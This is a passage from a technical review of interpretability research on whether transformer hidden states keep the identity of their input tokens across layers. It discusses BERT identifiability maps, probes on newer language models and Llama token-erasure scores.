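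In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) gave the decoder the output of intermediate encoder layers instead of the last one. They used a version of NLLB, a translation model for about 200 languages, that has 12 encoder layers. One example was an English sentence about someone called Siminoff appearing on the shopping channel QVC in late 2017. From the first layer, the decoder produced fluent French that mentioned television but had little else to do with the source. "Siminoff" and "QVC" appeared from layer 5, "shopping" from layer 7, and the time of year from layer 11.

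The names were in the input from the start, so the lower layers may have held them even though they were absent from the early outputs. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the logit lens, is affected by representations drifting between layers. Tang and colleagues' decoder could translate from bare embeddings because it had learned to use them, whereas Langedijk and colleagues' decoder had learned to use only the top layer. The encoder therefore changes the form of a word considerably, even if it keeps the word's identity. The outputs from intermediate layers also followed the source word order more closely than human translations did, which fits the finding that encoder states retain position.

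*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) tested an NLLB encoder on 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The encoder's states start out sensitive to the surface form of words and are most alike across languages at layer 10. At layer 11, different concepts move further apart, and grammatical details of verbs and pronouns become more distinct. This late change somewhat resembles token reconstruction in a masked model, but the study used single words and template sentences to compare meanings across languages, and didn't test whether the encoder still distinguishes two source words with the same meaning.

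## Recovering BERT's input tokens with a learned projection

The 2019 curves can fall simply because context outweighs the token in a state. A trained projection can avoid this problem by ignoring the directions that carry context. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used one in *On Identifiability in Transformers* to look for BERT's input tokens. They wanted to check the common assumption that a deep state still represents the word at its position. Researchers rely on this assumption when they draw attention weights as lines between words or probe a deep state for properties of that word.

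### Token identifiability

Let xᵢ be the vector that enters the first layer at position i, and eᵢ the state at that position after some layer. Brunner and colleagues call the state identifiable if some function maps it back to its own xᵢ. Their function has two steps:

c(eᵢ) = NN(g(eᵢ))

Here g maps the state to an estimate of the input vector, and NN returns the nearest input vector from the same text. In "Thanks for all the fish", the state at "fish" counts as identifiable if the estimate is closer to the input vector of "fish" than to those of the other four words. The token identifiability rate is the share of states that are identifiable.

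The texts are 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, a collection for testing whether two sentences paraphrase each other. They contain 21,723 tokens, with 26 to 92 per pair. The paper gives an average of 58, but its totals imply about 53. The model is BERT-base, which has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers.

The researchers tried three versions of g. A direct lookup leaves the state unchanged. A linear map multiplies it by a trained 768 × 768 matrix. A small neural network passes it through one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. They trained a separate map and network for each layer and tested them on sentence pairs kept out of training.

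With the direct lookup, states stay close to their inputs up to layer 4, and then the identifiability rate falls steadily. The rate also falls with depth when using the linear map, but the map still recovers 93% of tokens at the last layer. One matrix can therefore undo most of the drift away from the input. The small network does about as well as the linear map when both use cosine distance, which compares only the angles of vectors. Straight-line distance works less well, so Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT encodes identity mainly in the angle.

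The drift also happens in small steps, as even the direct lookup did well at matching each state to the states one layer below. Maps trained to recover words one to three positions away succeeded much less often, and their success rate fell with depth, so the states retain more information about their own token than about its neighbours.

### Moving a map to another layer

Brunner and colleagues then tested each map on the states of other layers. The map trained at layer 1 loses accuracy quickly and falls below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map trained at layer 12 identifies 94% of tokens there and does even better on most earlier layers. The map trained at layer 6 does well on earlier layers and worse on later ones.

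This asymmetry would arise if a token starts out encoded in many directions and context gradually replaces it in some of them. Suppose layer 1 distinguishes "is" from "are" along two directions, and later layers use one of these for context instead. A map trained at layer 1 uses both directions, so at layer 12 it partly reads context. A map trained at layer 12 uses only the direction that still encodes the token, which works just as well at layer 1.

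The last layer is a partial exception, because even a map trained at layer 11 loses accuracy abruptly there. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage follows another. That task uses only the final state of a special token at the start of the text, so it doesn't train the other final states to preserve their input tokens. But BERT trains on masked prediction at the same time, and that task does use the other final states. An equally plausible explanation is that the last layer's states have to suit the output layer that predicts words.

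### How hard is the choice?

The method scores 93% when choosing only among the tokens of one text, which is easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time among 58 candidates, but almost never among the vocabulary's 30,522 items.

Suppose the vocabulary were divided at random into 400 groups, and a state revealed only its word's group. That would leave about 76 candidates in the vocabulary, but few of the other candidates would appear in a text of 58 different words. Picking at random among the text's words in that group would give the right answer 93% of the time. Identifying the group takes only 8.6 bits, compared with 14.9 bits to single out one item from the whole vocabulary.

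Position makes the test even easier. The target xᵢ is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks the first or second sentence. A map that recovered only the position would therefore get every token right without identifying any words. In one of the pairs, a business "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy" in the first sentence and "does not fit our long-term growth strategy" in the second. The two input vectors for "strategy" differ only in position and segment, so a map that recovered only the word could not tell them apart.

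Brunner and colleagues reply that BERT can't rely on position alone, because Lin and colleagues had found that it discards much of its positional information after layer 3. That makes a purely positional explanation unlikely, but even a rough position would narrow 58 candidates to a few, and a little information about the word could then be enough to identify the right one. Training the map to predict the token embedding alone would have removed this shortcut.

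Repeated words might also help because attention can bring in a word's identity from its copy in the other sentence. The results were similar on CoLA, a set of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, so the paraphrases can't be the main reason for the high scores. With so few tokens, however, random guessing is right 9% of the time.

### Choosing from the whole vocabulary

The best evidence that BERT's output states identify their tokens comes from a study of copyright. Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, asked whether libraries could safely publish BERT's states in place of protected books. They trained a classifier to name the vocabulary item behind each output state, and counted a sentence as recovered only if every token was right. They used three collections of fan fiction and one of older books from Project Gutenberg, and tested each classifier on new text from its own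 collection:

| Share of training text used | Fan fiction | Project Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 97–98% | 91% |
| 1% | 75–79% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 18–22% | 4% |

When trained on the full sets of 2.7 to 5.9 million lines, the classifier recovers almost every sentence without using position as a shortcut. Kao and colleagues used BERT's own output layer for the same choice, and it made more errors.

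The states are the same in every row of the table, so the fall from 99% to about 20% comes entirely from the classifier. A classifier must be trained on examples of a word before it can predict that word. The linear map predicts an embedding, so it could in principle identify a word missing from its training data, which may be why it works with about 15,000 training tokens.

The classifier's errors also show that choosing only among the tokens of one text can hide mistakes. One test sentence contrasts a man's "inferiors" with his "equals". The classifier trained on 1% of the data produced "subordinates" for "inferiors", and the one trained on 0.1% produced "enemies". Neither word occurs in the sentence, so a method restricted to its tokens could not have made these mistakes.

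Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, recovered tokens by search, without a trained classifier. They adjusted a score for every vocabulary item at every position to find an input whose states, at all positions together, matched the given ones. On a sample text, 1% of the recovered tokens were wrong at layer 6 of BERT and 15% at layer 9, the highest layer they tested. For instance, "black yeti" became "white yeti". The search itself caused some of these errors, since the error rate at layer 9 fell to 6% when the researchers added a little noise to the states. Their result concerns the layer as a whole, because other positions may supply information that one state lacks. For left-to-right models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that a search over candidate tokens can recover the input exactly.

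### How much of a state depends on its own token

A token can be recoverable from a state that mostly reflects other words. To measure this, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly a state would respond to a tiny change in each input vector. The share of input i in the state at position j is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The numerator is the size of the gradient of the state with respect to one input, and the denominator makes the shares of all inputs add up to 1. This method, called gradient attribution, is usually used to explain a model's output, but here it is applied to hidden states.

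| After layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens for which another input has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant ones gain influence in deeper layers. For example, "growth" contributes to the state at "strategy". Nouns, verbs and adjectives keep a larger share of their own input than determiners and prepositions do.

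At the last layer, a token's own input has a 10.7% share of the influence on its state. In a text of 58 tokens, the other inputs average 1.6% each, so the token's own input still has nearly seven times the influence of an average one. The 10.7% share therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the token has disappeared. The share also depends on text length and is larger in CoLA's short sentences. The formula measures the size of each effect but ignores its direction, and many words can influence a state along some directions while the token's identity remains readable along others.

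The two tests together suggest that the linear map often finds the right token even when another one influences the state more. At the last layer, another input has more influence for 30% of tokens, but the map fails for only 7%, so this happens for at least 23% of tokens.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* criticizes the gradient method for ignoring the size of the input vector. An input with a steep gradient can still contribute little if its vector is short. The paper instead compares the lengths of the vectors that each input contributes to an attention step's output. By this measure, other tokens supply 18.8% of the output in BERT-base on average, and never more than 61.3%. The gradient method assigns them a median of about 69% after the first layer alone. Part of this gap may come from the feed-forward step, which only the gradient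 method includes. *GlobEnc* (2022) compromises by multiplying each gradient by its input vector before measuring the size.

Small contributions also accumulate across layers. If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8% of what was there, about 8% of the original would remain at the end. These ratios of lengths don't strictly multiply, but the calculation shows that mild mixing in each layer can leave only a small share of the original at the top.

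### Why no rebuilding stage appears

Voita and colleagues' masked model becomes less specific to its tokens and then rebuilds them near the output. Brunner and colleagues' results for BERT show only a decline. The tests differ in several ways:

| Test | Compares each state with | Must tell the token apart from | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (6 layers) | States of the same layer | The other 999 most frequent subwords | Recovers |
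| Nearest neighbours (6 layers) | States of the same layer | The ten words with the most similar embeddings | Recovers |
| Direct lookup (12 layers) | Input vectors | Other tokens of the same text | Falls |
| Linear map (12 layers) | Input vectors, after a trained projection | Other tokens of the same text | Falls to 93% |

Depth is an unlikely explanation, because the cluster estimate also showed token identity recovering in the 24-layer model that Wettig and colleagues trained with BERT's 80/10/10 split. BERT-base is between that model and the 2019 one in depth, so the estimate would probably show recovery there too if someone applied it.

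The comparison with input vectors matters more, at least for the direct lookup. In the cluster estimate, a token counts as recovered when its states form a separate cluster, wherever that cluster lies. The direct lookup finds a recovery only if the states move back towards their input vectors. That movement isn't necessary, because BERT's output layer contains a hidden layer that can transform the final states before scoring the vocabulary.

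That can't explain the result for the linear map, which can learn a different projection at every layer. But there was little to recover, since the map could still identify at least 93% of the tokens. Its accuracy also improves little when an upper layer only enlarges differences that the map can already detect. Drawing the candidates from a single text would hide some of the recovery as well, because rebuilding helps to separate "is" from "are", "was" and "were", and one text rarely contains all four. Position information fades with depth in masked models, and losing it could even lower the map's score while the words themselves become more distinct.

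The linear map's results support the view that the 2019 curve for the masked model reflects how prominent the token is among everything else in the state. Applying the map and the cluster estimate to the same states would test this directly. Brunner and colleagues studied only BERT, so we can't tell from their results whether input tokens are equally readable in a left-to-right model.

### Replacing a token with its nearest neighbour

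Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) revisited token identifiability in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, using a BERT model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They replaced one token at a time with the vocabulary item whose embedding points in the most similar direction, and measured how far the hidden states moved. In each of 500 reviews, they tracked the five replacements that changed the embeddings least, which mostly involved punctuation marks and numbers.

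The distance between the original and altered states grew with depth, except at the last layer. Conti and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper layers mix the input more and preserve it less faithfully. The growth fits with mixing, because attention can spread one change to many positions, but it is weak evidence that information is lost. If the deep states no longer depended on which of two tokens was in the text, the distance would be zero.

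They also looked up the nearest vocabulary item for each state in one review. At the position of "ashamed", the word itself ranked first up to layer 9, fell to second at layer 10 and dropped out of the top five at layer 11. By the last layer, "scenery" came up repeatedly across the review, although the review doesn't contain the word.

This example uses the direct lookup again, with the whole vocabulary as candidates and a model whose last layers have adapted to a different task. The model judges a review using only the final state of the special token at the start, so fine-tuning does not push the other final states to keep resembling their words. When Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks, states became much harder to trace through the last layer by straight-line distance, but only slightly harder by angle. Conti and colleagues conclude that states from about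 layer 8 onwards become less identifiable and no longer make sense in terms of the embeddings. Their example supports the second claim, but testing the first would require training a map on the fine-tuned states, because a trained map recovered most tokens from the original BERT even where the direct lookup failed.

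## Probes for word and token identity in newer language models

Brunner and colleagues tested their trained map only on BERT. Two later studies trained probes on much larger models, most of them left-to-right. In both, the word or token generally becomes harder to identify in deeper layers. But neither reproduces the contrast that Voita and colleagues found in 2019, where left-to-right models steadily lose token identity and masked models recover it.

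### Predicting the dictionary word

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models for a word's lexeme and its inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word behind the different forms, so "walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme. The inflection is the grammatical form, such as the past tense that "walked" shares with "jumped". The models range from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the texts are in six languages.

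The English texts contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 lexemes in 11,720 forms. Li and Subramani ran whole sentences through each model and took the state at each word from every layer. If the tokenizer had split a word, they used the state at its last piece. For each layer they then trained a linear probe, which finds its weights in a single calculation:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is a hidden state, each row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct lexeme and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty λ = 0.01 discourages large weights. Multiplying a new state by W gives a score for every lexeme. They also trained a small neural probe with one hidden layer of 64 units.

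These are some of the linear probe's results for English lexemes, by depth in the network:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-2-Small | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
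| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2% | 88.3% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Li and Subramani report that in English, probe accuracy for word identity starts between 80% and 100% in the early layers and then falls, most steeply in encoder-only models such as BERT and least in large left-to-right models. Accuracy for inflection stays at about 90% or higher throughout.

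The left-to-right models divide into two groups. In GPT-2 and Pythia, accuracy falls at every step, as the 2019 results would suggest. In Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, it falls to a low halfway through the layers, rises by 4 to 10 points and then usually falls again. Llama shows this pattern only faintly. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. But OLMo-2 trained on far more text (4 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion), and the two designs also differ.

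### What a control task measures

A probe can score well because it has memorized a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. If the real task is to name a word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar no longer helps, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They define selectivity as

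selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A neural probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural one could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing words.

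Researchers usually take low selectivity to mean that they can't tell whether a probe has relied on spurious features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and found low selectivity for lexemes, mostly between 5 and 18 points in English after the first layer. They call this near zero and similarly conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly comes from surface correlations.

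But those surface correlations are the subject of interest in a study of word identity. Hewitt and Liang point out that a control probe must identify the word behind each state before it can give the right label. The lexeme task requires nearly the same thing, since a form such as "walked" almost always determines its lexeme. Its main advantage over the control task is that several forms can share a label, so a probe that has learned "walk" may also get "walked" right.

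English has only about 1.5 forms per lexeme. The Chinese texts have 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 forms, so the two tasks are practically identical. Selectivity for Chinese must therefore be close to zero however clearly the states encode the word, and the linear probe's scores on the two tasks differ by at most 0.3 points.

Low selectivity therefore suggests that the probe gains little from any similarity between "walk" and "walked", not that the states have lost the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questioned the assumption that a representation can't already encode what a random task requires. If each word has one fixed label, a state that identifies the word encodes everything the task needs.

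The control accuracy is useful in its own right, because it shows how well the linear probe can recognize the word form, which is closer to token identity than the lexeme is. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives these values:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 76.4% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 45.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-2-Small | 74.0% | 56.6% | 51.9% | 48.4% | 40.9% |
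| Pythia-6.9B | 98.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 63.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.1% | 77.9% | 60.3% | 63.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.8% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.0% |

The steady fall and the low at half depth both remain, so neither comes from asking for the lexeme instead of the form.

The inflection results also show some loss of word identity. In BERT-Base, selectivity for inflection rises from 34.8 points at the bottom layer to 60.9 at the top, while accuracy rises by less than 2 points. Almost all of the increase in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 58.6% to 34.2% as individual words become harder to recognize. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, where the upper layer gave slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy but higher selectivity than the lower layer. They suggested that probes could read word identity more easily from the lower layer.

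### Neural probes and attention outputs

At half depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identifies 61.0% of lexemes and the neural probe 90.1%, so most of the words that the linear probe misses are evidently still identifiable from the state. In BERT-Base, the figures are 66.5% and 80.8%. Li and Subramani suspect that some of the neural probe's advantage is memorization, because its selectivity is lower. But memorizing a word's label helps on new examples only if the word can be identified from the state.

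At the top of most left-to-right models, the neural probe does worse than the linear one. It scores 50.6% to the linear probe's 72.8% in Gemma-2-2B, and 7.5% to 53.0% in GPT-2-Small. The neural probe compresses each state into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lexemes, so it isn't simply a stronger version of the linear probe.

Li and Subramani also trained probes on the output of attention, before it is added to the residual stream. In the middle layers, these probes identified roughly 20% to 40% of lexemes, compared with 60% to 90% for probes on the residual stream. Both kinds of probe identified 70% to 100% of inflections.

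This makes sense, because the residual stream can carry a word's own embedding through the layers, while attention mixes in information from other positions. Neighbouring words often reveal an inflection, as "two" does in "two keys", but they seldom reveal the exact word. The result doesn't show that attention removes the word from the stream. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Li and Subramani averaged the outputs of all the heads in a layer, which can blur information that the heads hold separately.

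### Size, training and language

The steeper fall in encoder-only models may be due more to model size than to masked training. BERT-Base and GPT-2-Small both have 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and their top-layer accuracies are similar, at 50.7% and 53.0%. Within the GPT-2 family, top-layer accuracy rises from 53.0% to 57.7% and 60.9% as the hidden states grow to 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions. Larger models may keep words more distinct, but larger hidden states also give a linear probe more weights to fit, which could raise accuracy too.

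DeBERTa-v3 falls the furthest, but it isn't a good test of masked prediction because it was trained to detect which tokens another network had replaced, not to predict the original tokens.

Li and Subramani also probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several points in training and found that lexeme accuracy was highest at the early checkpoints and then tended to decline. If longer training lowers accuracy in masked models too, it can't explain why the 2019 masked model recovered the identity of its input tokens.

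Post-training makes little difference. At the top layer, the instruction-tuned versions of six models score between 0.6 points lower and 5.5 points higher than the originals. The models whose scores reach a low at half depth do so both before and after tuning.

The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Li and Subramani report the largest fall in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, but their detailed results don't show this for either probe. The linear probe ends between 61% and 80%, depending on the model. The neural probe ends between 23% and 44%, but it starts at only 46% to 60%. These are the averages over the six models tested in each language:

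| Language | Linear, 0% depth | Linear, 25% | Linear, 100% | Neural, 25% | Neural, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 89% | 94% | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| French | 62% | 86% | 64% | 91% | 53% |
| German | 58% | 87% | 59% | 87% | 40% |
| Russian | 44% | 89% | 62% | 85% | 39% |
| Turkish | 65% | 97% | 75% | 59% | 33% |

At the top layer, Turkish has the best score with the linear probe and the worst with the neural one. This may be partly because the Turkish collection is small. It has 20,881 words, while the other four have between 44,166 and 193,320, and a neural probe can learn poorly from so few examples. The result is therefore better evidence about the probe than about how language models treat Turkish.

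The sharp rise over the first quarter of the network has a different cause. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that models assemble a word made of several tokens at its last token, in the early and middle layers. At the bottom of the network, the state at the last token contains no information about the earlier ones. If a tokenizer splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the probe's input there contains information only about "ed".

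The Goldfish models, which Li and Subramani included because each covers a single language, support this explanation. The Russian Goldfish model starts at 89.6% and declines, while the multilingual Qwen2.5-7B starts at 31.5% in Russian and climbs to 96.0%. The rise in Qwen reflects the model putting words together, not recovering token identity.

The recovery after half depth also depends on the language, so its cause isn't a fixed feature of the network's layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, English accuracy rises by 3.9 points between half and three-quarter depth, but accuracy in the other five languages falls.

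### A probe for the token itself

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, probed for the exact token instead of the lexeme. Their probe transforms a hidden state h and compares the result with the rows of the input embedding matrix:

z = Wh + b

sᵥ = (z · eᵥ) / (‖z‖ ‖eᵥ‖)

Here eᵥ is the embedding of vocabulary item v, and sᵥ is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the transformed state. A softmax over the scaled scores gives the probability of each item. The matrix W starts as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages large departures from the identity. Before training, the probe therefore picks the embedding closest in direction to the state.

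The method resembles Brunner and colleagues' linear map, but the candidates are the whole vocabulary and the target contains no position embedding. Unlike Li and Subramani's linear probe, which learns separate weights for every lexeme, this probe uses the same W and b for all tokens, so it can in principle identify a token that was missing from its training text.

Rizwan and colleagues trained one probe per layer on up to 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning. They also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a version of KaLM-Embedding built on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. These two are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison.

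The probe identifies tokens with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Its accuracy falls to a low around the middle of the network, partly recovers in later layers, and declines again near the output. Li and Subramani found the same pattern in two older models, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2, using a different kind of probe.

The description of the probe's training mentions next-token labels, but the probe's definition uses the token at the same position. The high accuracy in the earliest layers fits the definition, because a state that has barely changed from its embedding contains much more information about its own token than about the next one.

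They report no control task for this probe. Random labels would be of limited use as a control, since the probe would still have to recognize the token to give its label. But they could still measure how much of the score depends on the probe's capacity, for instance by pairing each token with another token's embedding and training a new W.

### The low under full attention

Rizwan and colleagues also found the low in the middle of their KaLM model, so it can persist without the causal mask and after training for a different objective. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) describes the recipe for a smaller model in the same series. Its developers took a pretrained left-to-right model, removed the causal mask so that every position could attend to the whole text, and continued with contrastive training, which brings the vectors of related texts closer together and moves those of unrelated texts apart.

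A model trained with full attention from the start might not develop a low at half depth. KaLM was originally a left-to-right model, so its middle layers may have kept much of their earlier organization. *Causal2Vec* (2025) warns that removing the causal mask afterwards creates a mismatch with pretraining. BERT, which attended in both directions from the start, shows a continuous decline in Li and Subramani's results, with no low at half depth.

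Rizwan and colleagues also considered whether the token becomes hard to read because all the states in a text crowd into a few directions. They measured this with

H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the states, scaled to add up to 1. If every state points in the same direction, one eigenvalue is 1 and H is 0. If 50 states have equal length and are all perpendicular, H reaches log 50, its maximum for 50 states. In the left-to-right models, H falls towards the middle layers and rises again later, so the low in token accuracy roughly coincides with the most crowded layers. Under full attention, H stays roughly constant with depth and the low still appears. Crowding can't be the general cause, then, though it may contribute in some models.

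Some information also seems to remain easy to read in the middle layers. Across the middle of Gemma-2-2B, probe accuracy for inflection falls only from 97.4% to 96.3% and then recovers to 97.2%, while accuracy for lexemes falls by 12 points and regains 10. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in Gemma 3 for word senses, such as the two meanings of "bank", but a sense label usually implies a particular word, so a probe that can't identify the word will also be less accurate on its sense.

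### What comes back in a left-to-right model

With causal attention, only the preceding words could add information about the token, and those are available from the first layer on. It seems more likely that the middle layers still contain most of the information the probe recovers from the upper layers, and that the upper layers make it easier to decode linearly.

The neural probe supports this for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scores 95.9%, 90.1% and 88.6% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, without the low that the linear probe shows at half depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the neural probe still shows that low, scoring 86.8%, 73.2% and 81.2% at the same depths. The probe's 64 hidden units may be too few to read that model's middle layers, or the states at different words may be too similar there for a probe to separate with the available training data.

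The recovery also suggests that the next token doesn't simply replace the current one in the hidden state. In Gemma-2-2B, Lys and colleagues found that the state starts to resemble the next token's embedding more than the current token's at about 65% depth. Yet the linear probe identifies more words at 75% depth than at 50%, so the current word can become easier to read from the state even as this shift happens.

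The claim that left-to-right models lose token identity steadily fits the probe results for GPT-2 and Pythia well, but not those for several newer families. In the newer models, the final decline fits next-token prediction best, since the last layers have to produce that prediction. The objective does not obviously explain the earlier fall and partial recovery.

### Why BERT shows no recovery

BERT presents the opposite problem. It has the same training objective that produced a recovery of token identity in the 2019 masked model, but Li and Subramani's linear probe identifies words less and less accurately in higher layers. The control accuracy falls in the same way, so the difference between lexemes and word forms can't explain the decline. Probing only the last piece of a split word can't explain much of it either, because BERT's tokenizer splits only about 7% of the words.

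The choice of words may matter more. The 2019 estimate covers the 1,000 most frequent subwords, which include many function words such as "the" and "of". Li and Subramani's English data contains only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and each lexeme occurs seven times on average. Most of the errors are on rare words. A probe trained on so few examples can fail even when the state contains enough information to identify the word, as Kugler and colleagues showed when they tested BERT with less training text.

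The difference between linear probes and clusters could also matter a lot in some newer models. In the middle of Pythia-6.9B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation among the states, while in Llama-3.1-8B it takes 2,051 directions to account for that much. Li and Subramani attribute the dominance of one direction in Pythia to a few dimensions with extremely large values.

The linear probe still identifies 86.5% of the lexemes there. If the extreme values vary across ordinary words, the clusters would mostly reflect those values, and the 2019 estimate would show a severe loss of token identity. If the extreme values occur at only a few positions, those would form their own clusters and the rest would be less affected. The probe results alone are not enough to infer the cluster curves for these models.

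Rizwan and colleagues didn't probe any masked models, so the question about masked training remains open. Their method would suit the four models that Wettig and colleagues trained with different masking recipes. If the linear probe also showed token identity recovering only in the models that make predictions at unchanged tokens, the evidence for this effect would no longer depend on clustering alone.

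### Words with more than one piece

The last-piece method matters much more for the left-to-right models, because the tokenizers of Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 split about 36% of the English words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Llama models the current token quickly becomes unreadable at the last piece of such words, but not at other tokens. The state at "ed" may come to represent "walked" while the token "ed" becomes harder to read from it. Li and Subramani's lexeme probe would then gain accuracy, while a token probe such as Rizwan and colleagues' would lose it. Rizwan and colleagues combine all positions in one curve, so last pieces could account for part of the fall they observe.

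## Llama models and the last piece of a multi-token word

The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters, splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of them means "north" or "east". The whole word is far more useful than the fragment "astern" for predicting what follows. Feucht and colleagues found that the last token of such words quickly becomes unreadable across the model's layers, while other tokens show no such drop. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so the training objective alone can't explain the difference.

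### Probes for a token and its neighbours

The researchers trained linear probes for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Each layer has five probes, trained to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens from a single hidden state. At "astern", for example, the correct predictions are "astern", the token after it and, going backwards, "he", "ort" and "n".

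The first test used the subjects of short factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the statements that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2), so it knew the names. In both models, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens falls steeply in the early layers at the last token of these names, and also at the last tokens of names and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

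The probes' limited exposure to names in training doesn't seem to explain the drop. If it did, the first and middle tokens of names should show as large a drop, but the main text reports none for them and an appendix reports a milder one. Token sequences from names were also no rarer in the probes' training text than other sequences. And when a name is a single token, the token before it stays readable almost 100% of the time, so the drop seems to require several pieces that the model can combine.

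The result for ordinary words is less clear-cut. Feucht and colleagues defined a word as anything between two spaces, so "together," presumably counts as a multi-token word that ends in a comma. By this definition, 80,606 of the roughly 256,000 tokens that Llama-2's tokenizer produced from Wikipedia text were the last pieces of multi-token words, or nearly a third of the tokens.

### The erasure score

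If the drop is a trace of the model combining tokens into a unit, one can search for units by looking for drops. The erasure score does this. Its main term is

δ(t, i) = P₁(t + i) − P₉(t + i)

Here P₁(t + i) is the probability that the layer 1 probe gives to the correct token i places away from position t, and P₉(t + i) is the layer 9 probe's probability for that token. If the probability of "he", read from the state at "astern", falls from 0.9 at layer 1 to 0.1 at layer 9, δ is 0.8.

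For a sequence of n tokens, the score adds up these drops for the two tokens before each position, adds the last token's own drop, and divides by 2n + 1. Drops for tokens that lie before the sequence count negatively. "Northeastern" has nine terms, six counted positively and three negatively. If the six drops inside the word were complete and the three outside it were zero, the score would be 6/9, or 0.67. The shorter candidate "he" + "astern" would lose points because its states also lose "ort", which lies outside it.

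As a side effect of the formula, the score also rises when a token before the sequence becomes easier to read between layers 1 and 9. "Storm", which Llama-2 splits into two tokens, scores 0.716, but drops in readability within a two-token sequence can contribute at most 2/5. Over 40% of its score must therefore come from earlier tokens becoming easier to read.

Feucht and colleagues scored every possible sequence in a document, kept the highest-scoring ones that didn't overlap, and listed the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. The list contains only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, partly because it excludes words that occur once, so the low figure doesn't mean that few words show the drop. When they used layer 5, 13, 17 or 21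 instead of layer 9, they found only 0.2% to 0.3% of the words.

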